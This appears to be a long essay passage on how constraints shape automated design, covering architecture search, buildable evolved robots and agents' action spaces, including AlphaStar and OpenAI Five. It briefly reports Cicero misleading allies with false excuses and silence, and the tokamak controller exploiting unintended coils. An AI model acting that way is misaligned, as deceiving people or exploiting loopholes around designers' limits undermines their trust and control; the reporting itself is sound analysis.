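*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) went further and removed the ready-made layers. It evolved complete learning algorithms, including the rule for updating the weights, from basic mathematical operations. The search found simple neural networks and then improved them with techniques such as normalised gradients and averaging the weights over time. When data were scarce, it produced something like dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it memorising examples. People still chose the operations and the tasks, but they had not supplied these techniques as building blocks, so the search deserves more credit for finding them than DARTS does for choosing a convolution from a list. However, the search took a very large amount of computation, and the techniques named in the paper's summary were already known.

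*Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) took the opposite approach and made the space itself the thing to be designed. It began with AnyNet, a broad space of image networks built from several stages, each a run of similar blocks. The researchers trained samples of networks and compared the distribution of errors across whole spaces, instead of looking for the single best network. They then narrowed the space step by step. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, sets out the rules:

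- All stages use the same bottleneck ratio, which is how much a block narrows the data internally.
- All stages use the same group width, which is how many channels a convolution processes together.
- Each stage has at least as many channels as the one before.
- Each stage has at least as many blocks as the one before.

The best remaining networks also widened at a roughly constant rate, so the final space, RegNet, sets the width of block j to approximately c₀ + cₐj. With a starting width of 32 and a slope of 16, for example, block 5 would have about 112 channels. A later adjustment gives all blocks in a stage the same width.

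RegNet is simpler than AnyNet and has a higher concentration of good networks. Humans imposed more structure on it than on AnyNet, but the researchers published the evidence for each restriction and tested the result in new settings. Its rules exclude every network that becomes narrower in its later stages. A designer with an unusual task can see this restriction and remove it.

### Language models as designers

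A language model can write a network directly as code, so in principle its search space has almost no limits, but researchers often add some. *PhaseNAS* (2025) uses a small language model to explore and a larger one to refine the best candidates. Every part must come from a predefined group of components, neighbouring parts must have matching dimensions, and the amount of computation must stay under a limit.

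AgentNAS gives the language model more freedom at first. The model inspects the data and proposes up to 160 networks, each with its own training recipe. It then divides its best design into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm searches the combinations, of which there are at most 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, roughly the size of the DARTS space. In a preliminary experiment, using a separate slot for every operation produced as many as 10⁹⁰ configurations, which Jeong and colleagues considered far too many.

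The system beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks. Because its stages run separately, the researchers could measure what each one contributed. Spherical is another image task. All the figures are error rates.

| Network | Spherical | CIFARTile | Chesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard human design | 71.65% | 52.87% | 40.65% |
| The same design, after evolution in a space the language model built around it | 53.51% | 21.99% | 40.19% |
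| The language model's own design | 45.08% | 11.20% | 33.84% |
| The language model's own design, after evolution | 38.71% | 8.48% | 31.39% |

These figures come from single runs, and the last one for Spherical was lucky. Over ten runs, evolution lowered the average error of the language model's designs from 47.4% to 45.2% on Spherical, from 10.3% to 9.1% on CIFARTile and from 36.6% to 34.6% on Chesseract. On three other tasks, it raised the average error slightly. Most of the improvement over the standard designs therefore came from the language model, and the search that followed contributed less, and less reliably.

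The training recipe complicates this, as it did for Yang and colleagues. When Jeong and colleagues retrained their final networks with einspace's recipe, their lead over einspace shrank from 28 points to under 8 on Spherical, and from 29 to 19 on CIFARTile. This test may be too harsh, since the search had chosen those networks to suit a different recipe. In another test, the language model kept its first CIFARTile design and tuned only the recipe. The error fell from 69.6% to 57.2%, but it fell to 11.2% when the model could also change the architecture, so the architecture mattered more on that task.

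Hardware also limited the search space. Every network had to train on a processor with 11 GB of memory, and during the search, training had to finish within an hour. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may favour small architectures. On one task, the standard human-designed network did not fit in memory.

These tests measure performance, which is only part of a claim to have discovered something. The changes that Jeong and colleagues describe mostly recombine known parts. On CIFARTile, evolution repeatedly added or strengthened channel attention, an established way of giving some channels more weight. On Chesseract, it added gates to networks that had none. One language model wrote the most distinctive design they describe, a chess network with a separate branch for each type of piece, after inferring from the data that the task involved chess. The researchers had hidden the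 names of seven of the 17 tasks, including this one, the only one of the seven that the model identified. That makes it less likely that the model just reproduced a published solution to a particular benchmark, but it could still draw on all the material about network design in its training data.

A familiar technique is weaker evidence of discovery when it comes from a language model than when it comes from *AutoML-Zero*. The language model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of dropout, for example, while *AutoML-Zero* evolved programs from basic operations without access to the literature. To show that a language model had invented a technique, researchers would need to search the earlier literature for it or test the model on a problem whose solution appeared after its training. Jeong and colleagues do neither, but they claim better performance, not new components.

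A language model can also leave a useful option out of the search space it designs. For Darcy Flow, where the task is to predict how fluid moves through a porous material, three language models all started with a Fourier neural operator, an established design that processes patterns by frequency. Evolution improved only Claude Opus 4.6's version. The search space Opus wrote included a lighter layer that scales each channel's frequencies separately, and evolution selected it. In the space written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, every alternative for that layer mixed the channels in the same way as the original, so there was no meaningfully different option to select.

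## Should evolved robots be limited to what can be built?

A robot body that works in a simulator may be impossible to build, whereas almost any neural network that a search returns will run on a computer with enough memory. This did not matter for Karl Sims's creatures, which existed only on a screen. Anyone who wants a physical robot has to apply the limits of manufacturing at some stage, and must choose which stage and how many good designs to give up.

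### Why some evolved bodies cannot be built

An evolved body may have two parts in the same place, a wheel attached to nothing, or a motor that needs more current than the battery can supply. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE) project ran into such problems when it tried to print and assemble evolved robots without human help. In most simulators, energy is unlimited, parts can have any shape, and nothing has to fit inside them, but a real wheel needs a motor, a circuit board, a cable and a way to attach it.

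Angus and colleagues distinguish the problem of unbuildable designs from the "reality gap", the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the world. A better simulator can narrow that gap, but it doesn't help when a body can't be built.

A designer can put a buildability rule in four places:

| Place | Example of a rule | What happens to an unbuildable body |
|---|---|---|
| Parts library | Use only bars and joints that the printer can make | The encoding cannot describe it |
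| Assembly grammar | Connect leg segments only through a joint | The grammar never produces it |
| Check on the finished body | No two parts may overlap | The program rejects or repairs it |
| Objective | Subtract points for each overlap | It scores badly but may still have offspring |

A parts library cannot prevent every fault, because some faults, such as two legs colliding, depend on the whole body. Penalties in the objective can't be applied when the evaluator is a physical test, because an unbuildable robot never gets a score to subtract from. Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping Artificial Evolution to Design Robots for Autonomous Fabrication*, reject penalties for this reason and recommend screening each genotype before using hours and materials to build the robot. Eiben (2021), in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, also lists this kind of filtering among the ways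 to make physical evolution feasible.

### Printed bars and motors

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, relied on the parts library, which contained bars, ball joints, motors that changed the length of a bar, and artificial neurons that drove the motors. Each run started with 200 empty robots, and mutations added, removed and altered parts for 300 to 600 generations. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network.

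A program then turned selected winners into solid models, and a 3D printer made each body in one piece, joints included, in 12 to 22 hours. People only had to snap in the motors. Lipson and Pollack deliberately kept the parts simple. Earlier projects had used more elaborate components, which led to acceptable robots sooner but excluded part of the design space.

They built three robots and compared them with their simulated versions, adjusting the distances because the physical robots were smaller:

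| Robot | Simulated distance | Physical distance | Physical as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 27% |

All three moved in the way the simulator predicted, but the limbs of the arrow and the pusher slipped on the floor because the simulated friction was unrealistic. The pusher was the best of the three in simulation, yet the tetrahedron travelled furthest in reality. Three robots are too few to establish a pattern, but this result would be expected if selection favours bodies that benefit from the simulator's errors. The parts library excluded bodies that could not be built, but it did not prevent the search from exploiting the unrealistic friction.

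The simulator also restricted how the robots could move. It treated every frame of a movement as a stable pose, which allowed crawling and walking but not jumping. Lipson and Pollack chose this kind of motion partly because it transfers more reliably to real robots.

### Rules for assembling the parts

In *Evolution of Generative Design Systems for Modular Physical Robots*, Hornby, Lipson and Pollack evolved L-systems, the rewriting rules that Hornby and Pollack had used to design tables. These L-systems built two-dimensional moving robots and their controllers from modules. They were attractive mainly because they reused modules, which makes a robot easier to test and build. According to a NASA summary of the approach, *Generative Representations for Automated Design of Robots*, it was still uncertain whether evolutionary search could produce designs complex enough for practical engineering.

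The rules in those robots evolved, whereas *RoboGrammar* (2020), by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, uses a fixed grammar that people wrote with insects, spiders and other arthropods in mind. One group of rules lays out the body as a row of segments, each with at most one pair of legs, and lengthens the legs. Another group replaces the resulting symbols with real components, such as links 10 or 15 cm long, several kinds of joint, and wheels. The two legs in a pair are always identical. A design can use up to 40 rule applications, which allows hundreds of thousands of different robots.

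The grammar can still produce a robot whose parts overlap in its starting pose, so the program discards such designs. For one of their search methods, Zhao and colleagues considered giving these designs a fixed low score, but decided that this would bias the search towards simple robots, whose parts are less likely to overlap. The method instead tries other ways of completing the same partial design, and abandons it only after 100 failures.

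The best designs varied with the terrain. Robots for ridged ground had long legs that could swing over obstacles, while some robots for flat ground had short, widely spaced legs that moved quickly. On simulated ice, one successful robot gripped the surface with compact front limbs and let its rear slide.

Zhao and colleagues call their designs "inherently fabricable", meaning that someone could build them in their simulated configurations. The grammar has no rules about batteries or cables, and the researchers leave the match between simulated and physical motion to future work. The sliding robot, for example, depends on a friction coefficient of 0.05, and Lipson and Pollack's simulator modeled friction inaccurately. When MIT News covered the project in *Computer-aided creativity in robot design*, the team was still planning to build and test some of the robots.

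### Checks and repairs

The ARE project had to deal with manufacturing directly. Each robot has a printed plastic skeleton, and a robot arm clips on ready-made modules called organs, such as wheels and sensors. A CPPN determines the shape of the skeleton and the positions of the organs.

Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Diverse, Manufacturable Robot Body Plans*, counted a simulated body as buildable if it passed five tests:

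- It has a skeleton.
- The skeleton connects to the central "head" organ.
- No parts overlap.
- No clip points downwards, where it would need printed supports that get in the way.
- The robot arm can reach every organ.

They compared random bodies with novelty search, a form of evolution that rewards a body for differing from the others instead of for performing well. Two versions of novelty search added a repair step that removed any organ that failed one of the last three tests. One repaired each body before scoring it, and the other repaired bodies only after evolution had ended. The table gives averages over 15 runs of 20,000 evaluations each. A "usable" body is buildable and has at least one wheel and one sensor. Diversity is a body's average distance from its 15 nearest neighbours in size, plastic and number of organs, multiplied by 1,000.

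| Method | Different bodies | Buildable | Usable | Diversity, all bodies | Diversity, usable bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bodies | 14,551 | 6.8% | 2.2% | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| Novelty search | 9,827 | 11.3% | 1.8% | 6.7 | 18.8 |
| Repair before scoring | 9,704 | 56.3% | 3.5% | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| Repair after evolution | 9,917 | 52.1% | 2.2% | 5.8 | 17.3 |

Repair made most bodies buildable, but largely by removing parts. A skeleton with no wheels or sensors passes all five tests, much as a program can pass its tests after a patch deletes the faulty feature. When bodies were repaired before scoring, only about 6% of the buildable ones were usable, compared with about 16% under plain novelty search. Buchanan and colleagues found that the repaired population stagnated around basic robots with few organs.

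Repair still roughly doubled the number of usable bodies, from about 177 to 340 per run. The loss of diversity is harder to judge, because the distance to the nearest neighbours grows when there are fewer bodies to compare. The last column therefore favours plain novelty search. Comparing all bodies is fairer, since the three novelty searches produced similar numbers of them. In that comparison, repair before scoring lowered diversity by about a tenth.

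The ARE team also tried rejecting unbuildable robots by giving them the lowest score. According to Angus and colleagues, this repeatedly ended lines of descent, and the few that survived could take over the population. Repair preserved more diversity, but it weakens the link between genotype and phenotype because it changes the body after the decoder has produced it.

In a later version, the decoder always placed a ring of plastic around the head so that every robot had somewhere to attach organs. The search then produced many flat, ring-shaped robots. The printer's limits also made this shape likely. Its plate was 280 mm wide and the head's base took up about 130 mm, which left only 75 mm on each side. The underside also had to be flat because printing started there, so evolution could not shape the part of the body that matters most for crossing rough ground.

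Screening can also help a search. In the *Bootstrapping* study, Buchanan and colleagues selected a varied set of buildable bodies and used them as the first generation for a maze task. Evolution converged faster from these bodies than from random ones, and on some tasks it also reached better results.

### Limits set by the power supply

Electrical power restricted the ARE robots in ways that a drawing of the body would not reveal. Each cable had a resistance of about 1 ohm, and an organ could fail if the voltage on its way there dropped by more than about 2 volts. In a leg with two joints, the current for the outer joint passes through both cables. If the joints draw I₁ and I₂ amps, the limit is

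I₁ + 2I₂ ≤ 2.

An inner joint drawing its full 1.25 amps therefore leaves about 0.37 amps for the outer one. Angus and colleagues suggest that strong inner joints might lead evolution towards robots that crawl, and strong outer joints towards robots that lift themselves up.

Each pair of sockets also shared a 2-amp supply, and a leg strong enough to carry the robot needed more than 1 amp, so the robot could have at most four walking legs even though its head had eight sockets. Legs could have no more than two joints, which ruled out the snake-like bodies that other projects had evolved.

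The team chose headphone cables because a robot arm could plug them in easily, and a nickel-metal hydride battery because lithium batteries were harder to charge safely without supervision. It did not have body plans in mind when it chose these components. Angus and colleagues say they did not understand the power problem well when they made the early decisions. They later added adjustable current limits so that a robot could have more joints if some were weaker.

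### Living robots and physical tests

Designers can also leave the search unrestricted and remove unbuildable designs at the end. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) evolved designs for "xenobots", small machines made of frog cells, in simulation and built the best ones by hand from living tissue. According to Buchanan and colleagues, before this step one filter removed designs whose behaviour changed too much when the simulation included noise. Another removed those that did not suit the building method or seemed unlikely to scale to future tasks.

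Unlike buildability rules, the noise filter should reject a movement that depends on an exact value of simulated friction. But it can't catch an error that is the same in every noisy trial. Both filters ran after evolution, so they didn't guide the search towards buildable designs. In the ARE experiment, a filter of this kind would have rejected almost 89% of the bodies from plain novelty search.

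The chosen cells act as a parts library, and the species they come from helps determine where the robot can work. *Biological Robots* notes that xenobots survive in fresh water without food, whereas robots made of mammalian cells would need a special medium with nutrients and carefully controlled carbon dioxide.

Testing every candidate physically removes the simulator's errors. Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) did this in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, using a robot arm that glued modules together. To make automatic assembly possible, they used very simple bodies of three to five cubes, controlled by an external computer.

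Physical tests can be exploited too. One ARE robot drives in a straight line because its castors catch in the gaps between the floor tiles. The tiles are real, so the score is accurate, but the robot might not drive straight on a smooth floor.

### Legal bodies and good bodies

In *PĀŅINI*, Debnath and Choudhury (2026) tried to separate a grammar's effect on validity from its effect on performance. Their grammar attaches two to eight legs at nearly equal angles around a body, with one to three segments per leg. Every body it produces is legal, compared with 0% to 82% of those produced by methods that edit bodies without regard to structure. "Legal" here means only that the simulator can load and run the body, a much weaker requirement than the ARE tests.

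The grammar's advantage was greatest when a body had to meet several requirements at once, such as enough support under the body and enough space between the feet. For eight-legged robots, a direct encoding with 64 independent numbers produced no acceptable body in 6,000 attempts, while the grammar succeeded between 1.0% and 13.1% of the time, depending on how strict the requirements were. In a related test, a short hand-written program that also spaced the legs evenly did about as well, so the benefit came from the spacing rather than the grammar itself. Even spacing also excludes any robot with most of its legs at one end.

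The bodies that the grammar allowed were not especially good at moving. Debnath and Choudhury compared 30 search methods by how far their robots travelled. Their own method had the best average rank but did not significantly outperform strong general-purpose optimisers. All 30 methods searched the same grammar, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much the grammar itself helps or hurts performance.

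A smaller experiment compared the grammar with unrestricted edits to the robot's description file. The unrestricted edits gave a legal body only 58.8% of the time, but their best robots scored 0.769 on average, against 0.351 for the grammar's. With only eight runs, the difference was not statistically significant. The grammar may exclude better robots, or the unrestricted search may have exploited the simulator. Nobody built the robots, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

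Debnath and Choudhury also tested a geometric check that rejected unsuitable bodies before simulation. With 40 simulations per run, the best score averaged 0.334 with the check and 0.339 without it, so the restriction did not clearly lower the score. The check saved simulations, since a random search needed about 12 attempts on average to find a body that met the requirements.

### Do constrained searches settle on familiar bodies?

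Allan Zhao told MIT News that most RoboGrammar designs ended up with four legs, and wondered whether human designers had been right to favour that number. They may have been right, but the grammar added legs only in identical pairs. The controller was also unlikely to find gaits that depend on momentum, so the search may have favoured bodies that are stable on four legs. When Zhao and colleagues let opposite legs differ, the search needed more iterations to reach the same reward, so an unusual body might lose only because the run ends too early.

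Other grammars restrict the body plan before the search begins. The grammar in *N-LIMB* (2022) describes more than 2.5 million robots, but all of them have four or six legs and left-right symmetry.

Convergence also depends on the search method. Lipson and Pollack used the same parts in every run, but some runs converged on closely related robots while others maintained very different bodies, partly because of how the runs selected parents. Some of the robots were symmetrical, although nothing in the code required or rewarded symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggest that symmetrical robots move in straighter lines and so cover more ground.

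The grammar in the *PĀŅINI* experiments allows 21 combinations of leg number and segments per leg. The original search settled on two segments per leg in all 24 runs and reached only three of the combinations. When Debnath and Choudhury prevented the search from narrowing its choice of segment number too far, it reached six combinations, and the average score rose slightly, from 0.403 to 0.411. The grammar was the same in both cases, so much of the original uniformity came from the search.

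### Robots designed by a language model

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-6 to design a robot from a picture and a list of tasks. The model also receives specifications for available motors and examples of how to assemble them. The design then goes through checks that cover many of the faults found in the ARE project. They test whether each part fits in the printer, whether tools can reach the screws, whether the structure can bear its loads, and whether the cables bend or twist too far as the joints move.

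These rules are more detailed than those in any of the grammars, and they apply after the model has proposed a design, so the model can combine parts in ways that nobody wrote into a grammar. But the picture already specifies the rough shape of the body, so the system can't show whether a language model would propose anything unfamiliar if it chose the body plan itself.

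## What do limits on an agent's actions and interface specify?

A parts library determines which robots a search can build. Similarly, an agent that learns by acting has an action space, the set of actions it can take at each step, and training can only produce policies made of those actions. With four actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten steps. Removing one action leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049, or about 6% of them. The rest of the interface, such as what the agent sees and how fast it can respond, also limits what it can do.

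### The tokamak's coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to hold hot plasma in place. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a reinforcement learning controller to set the coils. Dharna and colleagues recount the story from an interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. But it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Human engineers knew not to use those coils this way, so nobody had thought to state it as a rule.

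The physicists feared the machine might break and asked the team not to use the strategy again. The team removed the coils from the controller's action space and retrained it. The new controller stabilised the plasma without the strain.

Penalizing strain in the reward would have required measuring it and choosing how heavily to weight it. Removing the coils required neither, but it also ruled out gentle uses that might have been harmless. Retraining was a sensible precaution, because a controller that had learned to rely on the coils might have lost control of the plasma if engineers had simply disconnected them.

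Removing an action does not always remove the outcome it leads to. A game character that can only turn left can still face right by turning for longer. Cicero, an agent that Meta introduced in 2022, could still mislead other players despite a limit on its messages. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language before they all move at once. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero's messages had to match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was going to do. When it planned to betray an ally, a filter rejected its honest drafts as bad strategy, so it sent nothing. It often opened the next round by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time. The limit covered only statements about plans, so it did not prevent silence or false excuses.

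### AlphaStar's first matches

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and send armies against each other in real time. A player who acts fast enough can beat a larger army by controlling each soldier separately, so anyone testing an agent's strategy has to decide how fast the agent may act. Choi (2020), one of the developers of the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar, makes a similar point about chess in the thesis *AlphaStar*. Without a time limit, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, and with a microsecond per move it becomes a problem of writing efficient programs.

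DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none in December 2018, although TLO was not playing the race (one of the game's three factions) he specialised in. Vinyals and Silver, who led the project, gave the limits on its speed in an online question session. It could average at most 600 actions per minute over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute, and the system dropped any further actions. AlphaStar could therefore take 50 actions in five seconds if it acted more slowly for the rest of the minute. It also received data on every visible unit on the map, whereas a human has to move a camera to see them.

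DeepMind's announcement of these results, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the agent averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. It concluded that the agent had won through better decisions "rather than superior click-rate". Five days later, DeepMind added that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

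*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) is mainly about these bursts. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average action rate than MaNa and a lower five-second peak (495 actions per minute against 615). But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, with precise commands that probably won the game.

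Korzekwa then measured bursts of actions in 15 recorded games between professionals. Combat bursts usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for at least five seconds on six occasions in its five games against MaNa. Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and he is not an expert player. Still, the gap is large, and he concludes that AlphaStar's speed gave it enough of an advantage to have substantially influenced the match.

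AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, in which players often click far more than they need to. Another critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, quoted by Boing Boing, suspected that DeepMind had to set a loose cap to allow for these wasted clicks, and that AlphaStar then learned to use the allowance for useful ones. This is a guess about DeepMind's reasons, but it describes a real flaw in the cap, which counted actions regardless of what they accomplished.

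### The version in *Nature*

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) describes the second version. The team worked out new limits with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher.

| | December 2018 | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| View | Full data on all visible units | Full data only inside a movable camera window |
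| Fastest burst | 50 actions in 5 seconds | 22 non-duplicate actions in 5 seconds |
| Delay | About 350 ms on average | About 110 ms to respond, plus an average wait of 370 ms between observations |
| Games | One race, one map | All three races, four maps |

This version played anonymously on the game's public servers and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The limits were meant to ensure that it won by strategy rather than by acting quickly. One way to check this is with the game's own count of effective actions per minute. The peaks below are 99.9th percentiles.

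| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, peak | Humans, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar's peak action rates were well below those of its opponents, but this comparison is too favorable to AlphaStar. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* notes that people are more likely to waste actions by repeating a command, and Korzekwa found that Zerg players can produce huge bursts by holding down a key. Korzekwa also examined replays that players attributed to the new version, and these are more reassuring because its fastest bursts reached only about 380 actions per minute and did not occur in combat.

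Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different caps and rated them against a fixed set of other agents.

| Cap, relative to the one used | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

Halving the cap on the agent's action rate barely weakened it, so its strength did not depend on using the full allowance. More surprisingly, removing the cap made the agent worse. An uncapped agent can do everything a capped one can, so the search must have failed to find the better policies. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents refined their control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. The cap was meant to ensure fairness, but it also steered training away from an easy route to moderate success. These results come from shorter training runs on one map, with one race and no human opponents.

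For agents trained only on human games, the camera lowered the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" opponent from 96% to 87%.

AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select any set of its units at once and aim more accurately at places outside the camera window. It also received information that a person has to remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. According to the paper, AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its extra selection and aiming abilities, because training penalised it for departing from human habits. In Whigham's terms, a search bias discouraged behaviour that the language bias still allowed. TLO, who advised the team and is one of the paper's authors, wrote that the new version "doesn't feel superhuman" and was better than people in some respects and worse in others.

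The new limits therefore seem to have removed speed as the main explanation for AlphaStar's wins, but that doesn't mean strategy fully explains them. In the replays Korzekwa examined, the agent walled itself into its base, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that were failing. A player who makes these mistakes and still beats most Grandmasters is probably winning partly through accurate, well-practised execution at a speed humans can match. Many human players also win this way, and no cap on actions per minute would rule it out.

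### Testing whether speed matters

A designer can also vary a limit to find out how much the result depends on it. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) did this with agents that played capture the flag. On average, the agents tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after first seeing one, while humans took 559. When the researchers slowed the agents down, the agents' chance of winning did not change until their average response time for successful tags passed 375 milliseconds. At 448 milliseconds, it had dropped to 85%. Faster reactions were therefore not essential to the agents' success, although even the slowed agents made successful tags more quickly than the humans, who took 627 milliseconds.

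Agents limited to human reaction times can still differ widely in how they play and how often they win. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes three agents trained to play in different styles, all with their decisions delayed by an average of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of professional players of that game. Against professionals, the aggressive agent won 11 of 12 games, the balanced one 5 of 12, and the defensive one 5 of 10.

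Some limits make play fairer by accident. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), which discusses fairness between human and AI players, gives the example of "sticky actions" in Atari games, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers introduced sticky actions to add randomness, since the games otherwise play out identically every time, but they also prevent inhumanly fast reactions. Turning them off to get a cleaner experiment would therefore also let the agent react faster.

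### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls one hero. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of its games against the public. It played a reduced version in which only 17 of more than 100 heroes were available and neither side could use certain items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought the agents' items, chose which abilities they learned, and directed the courier that delivers items to heroes. As Choi notes, the five agents also shared everything they observed, which human teammates can't do.

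OpenAI relaxed many of the limits as training went on:

| | June 2018 | August 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The same five for both teams | 18, with each team choosing | 17, with each team choosing |
| Reaction time | 80 ms | 200 ms | About 217 ms on average |
| Couriers | Several that could not be killed | One that could be killed, by the end of the month | One that could be killed |

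The reaction-time limit became stricter while the other limits became looser, because they had different purposes. The reaction delay made play fairer by removing an advantage that would help the agents win, and it applied only to them. Limits such as the hero pool kept training manageable by removing what the agents could not yet handle, and human opponents often had to accept these limits too. Before the 2019 match, OpenAI spent several weeks training agents with up to 25 heroes. The agents reached roughly the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, but they were not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time.

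The scripts are harder to classify because they spared the agents from learning when to buy an item but also prevented them from discovering better purchases. OpenAI thought that the agents could eventually have learned these decisions and done better, but they reached the level it wanted while still using the scripts. The agents therefore won the 17-hero game with some of their decisions scripted by hand. Their victory is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce coordination and long-term planning, but no evidence that it could have mastered the full set of heroes.

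### When removing actions helps training

Designers very often limit an agent's actions to help it train. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that all the top entrants in competitions based on Doom and Minecraft had changed the action space. The winners of one Minecraft competition reduced it to ten actions. Entrants often removed "sneak" and "backward", and some made the agent attack all the time, which helped it learn to gather resources. An agent that always attacks would be unsuited to any task that requires leaving something intact.

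Designers mostly relied on intuition when changing an agent's set of actions, so Kanervisto and colleagues tested such changes. They trained agents with different sets of actions and compared how fast the agents learned and how well they eventually played.

| Game | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple goal-reaching task | Adding backward and sideways movement | Slower learning |
| Atari (five games) | Keeping only the buttons each game needs | No clear difference on average |
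| Doom | Adding more movement buttons | Better results in the harder scenarios |
| Doom | Replacing left and right turns with a continuous, mouse-like control | No learning except in the easiest scenario |
| Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game | Allowing backward movement | Slower learning |
| StarCraft II, collecting shards and fighting | Removing unneeded actions | No benefit |
| StarCraft II, gathering resources | Removing unneeded actions | Much faster learning |
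| StarCraft II, producing soldiers | Removing unneeded actions | Much better final results |

An untrained agent chooses at random, so a backward button keeps undoing its progress. This probably explains why the same button hurt performance in Obstacle Tower, where the agent has to explore. In StarCraft II, removing actions helped in the two tasks that involve building an economy or an army, where even random play improved with the smaller set. In Doom, the extra buttons gave the agent useful ways to move, and the smallest set limited its performance.

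In one odd Atari result, agents playing the racing game Enduro did better with all 18 buttons than with only the nine they needed, although the extra buttons did not let them do anything new. The two action spaces therefore had the same language bias, so the difference must come from how training explored them or from chance. Chance is possible because each result averages only five runs.

Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to start with only the necessary actions, replace continuous controls with a few fixed choices, and add actions back once the agent can learn. This is reasonable advice for getting a high score. It does not address the problem of a badly chosen reward, although Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment suggests that coarser actions can sometimes limit the damage. It also relies on the designer knowing which actions are necessary. A tactic that needs a removed button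 will never appear in the early runs, so the designer can't learn from them that the button is useful.

### Keyboards, controllers and tools

Many newer agents play through the same controls as people. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, sees the screen and acts with a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it can attempt games whose developers never built an interface for AI. NVIDIA's NitroGen, released at the end of 2025, acts through a virtual gamepad. That choice favours racing and platform games, which suit a gamepad much better than strategy games like StarCraft II do. Neither interface alone makes an agent human-like, because a program can press virtual keys faster and more precisely than any person. A fair contest would still need a delay or a cap on the agent's speed.

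Language models usually play games through a harness, software that turns the game's state into a prompt and the model's reply into button presses. The harness may also supply tools, such as a map, a notebook or a route planner. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played early Pokémon games in public. Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* that May, while Claude had not finished *Pokémon Red*, and many viewers took this as a comparison of the models.

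But the two models had different harnesses. Joel Zhang, the independent developer who built Gemini's, warned people not to treat the result as a benchmark. His software read the game's memory and gave Gemini a text description of its surroundings, including a map of the places it had explored. It also let Gemini call on separate copies of itself, with their own instructions, to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Google acknowledges in its report on the model that Gemini had trouble using the raw pixels of the screen. Gemini's first complete run took about 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run with the finished version took about half as long. With only one run of each, some of the difference may be luck, but the harness had improved as well as the model.

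One side of this dispute argues that a harness does part of the playing, so its developer deserves part of the credit. The other argues that people also use maps and notes, and that a model shouldn't fail at planning just because it reads a small, blocky screen badly. Each side is right about some tools. A text version of the screen replaces eyesight, much as AlphaStar's list of units did. A tool that finds the route through a maze replaces some of the planning the game is supposed to test, even if the model wrote the tool or another copy of the model finds the route.

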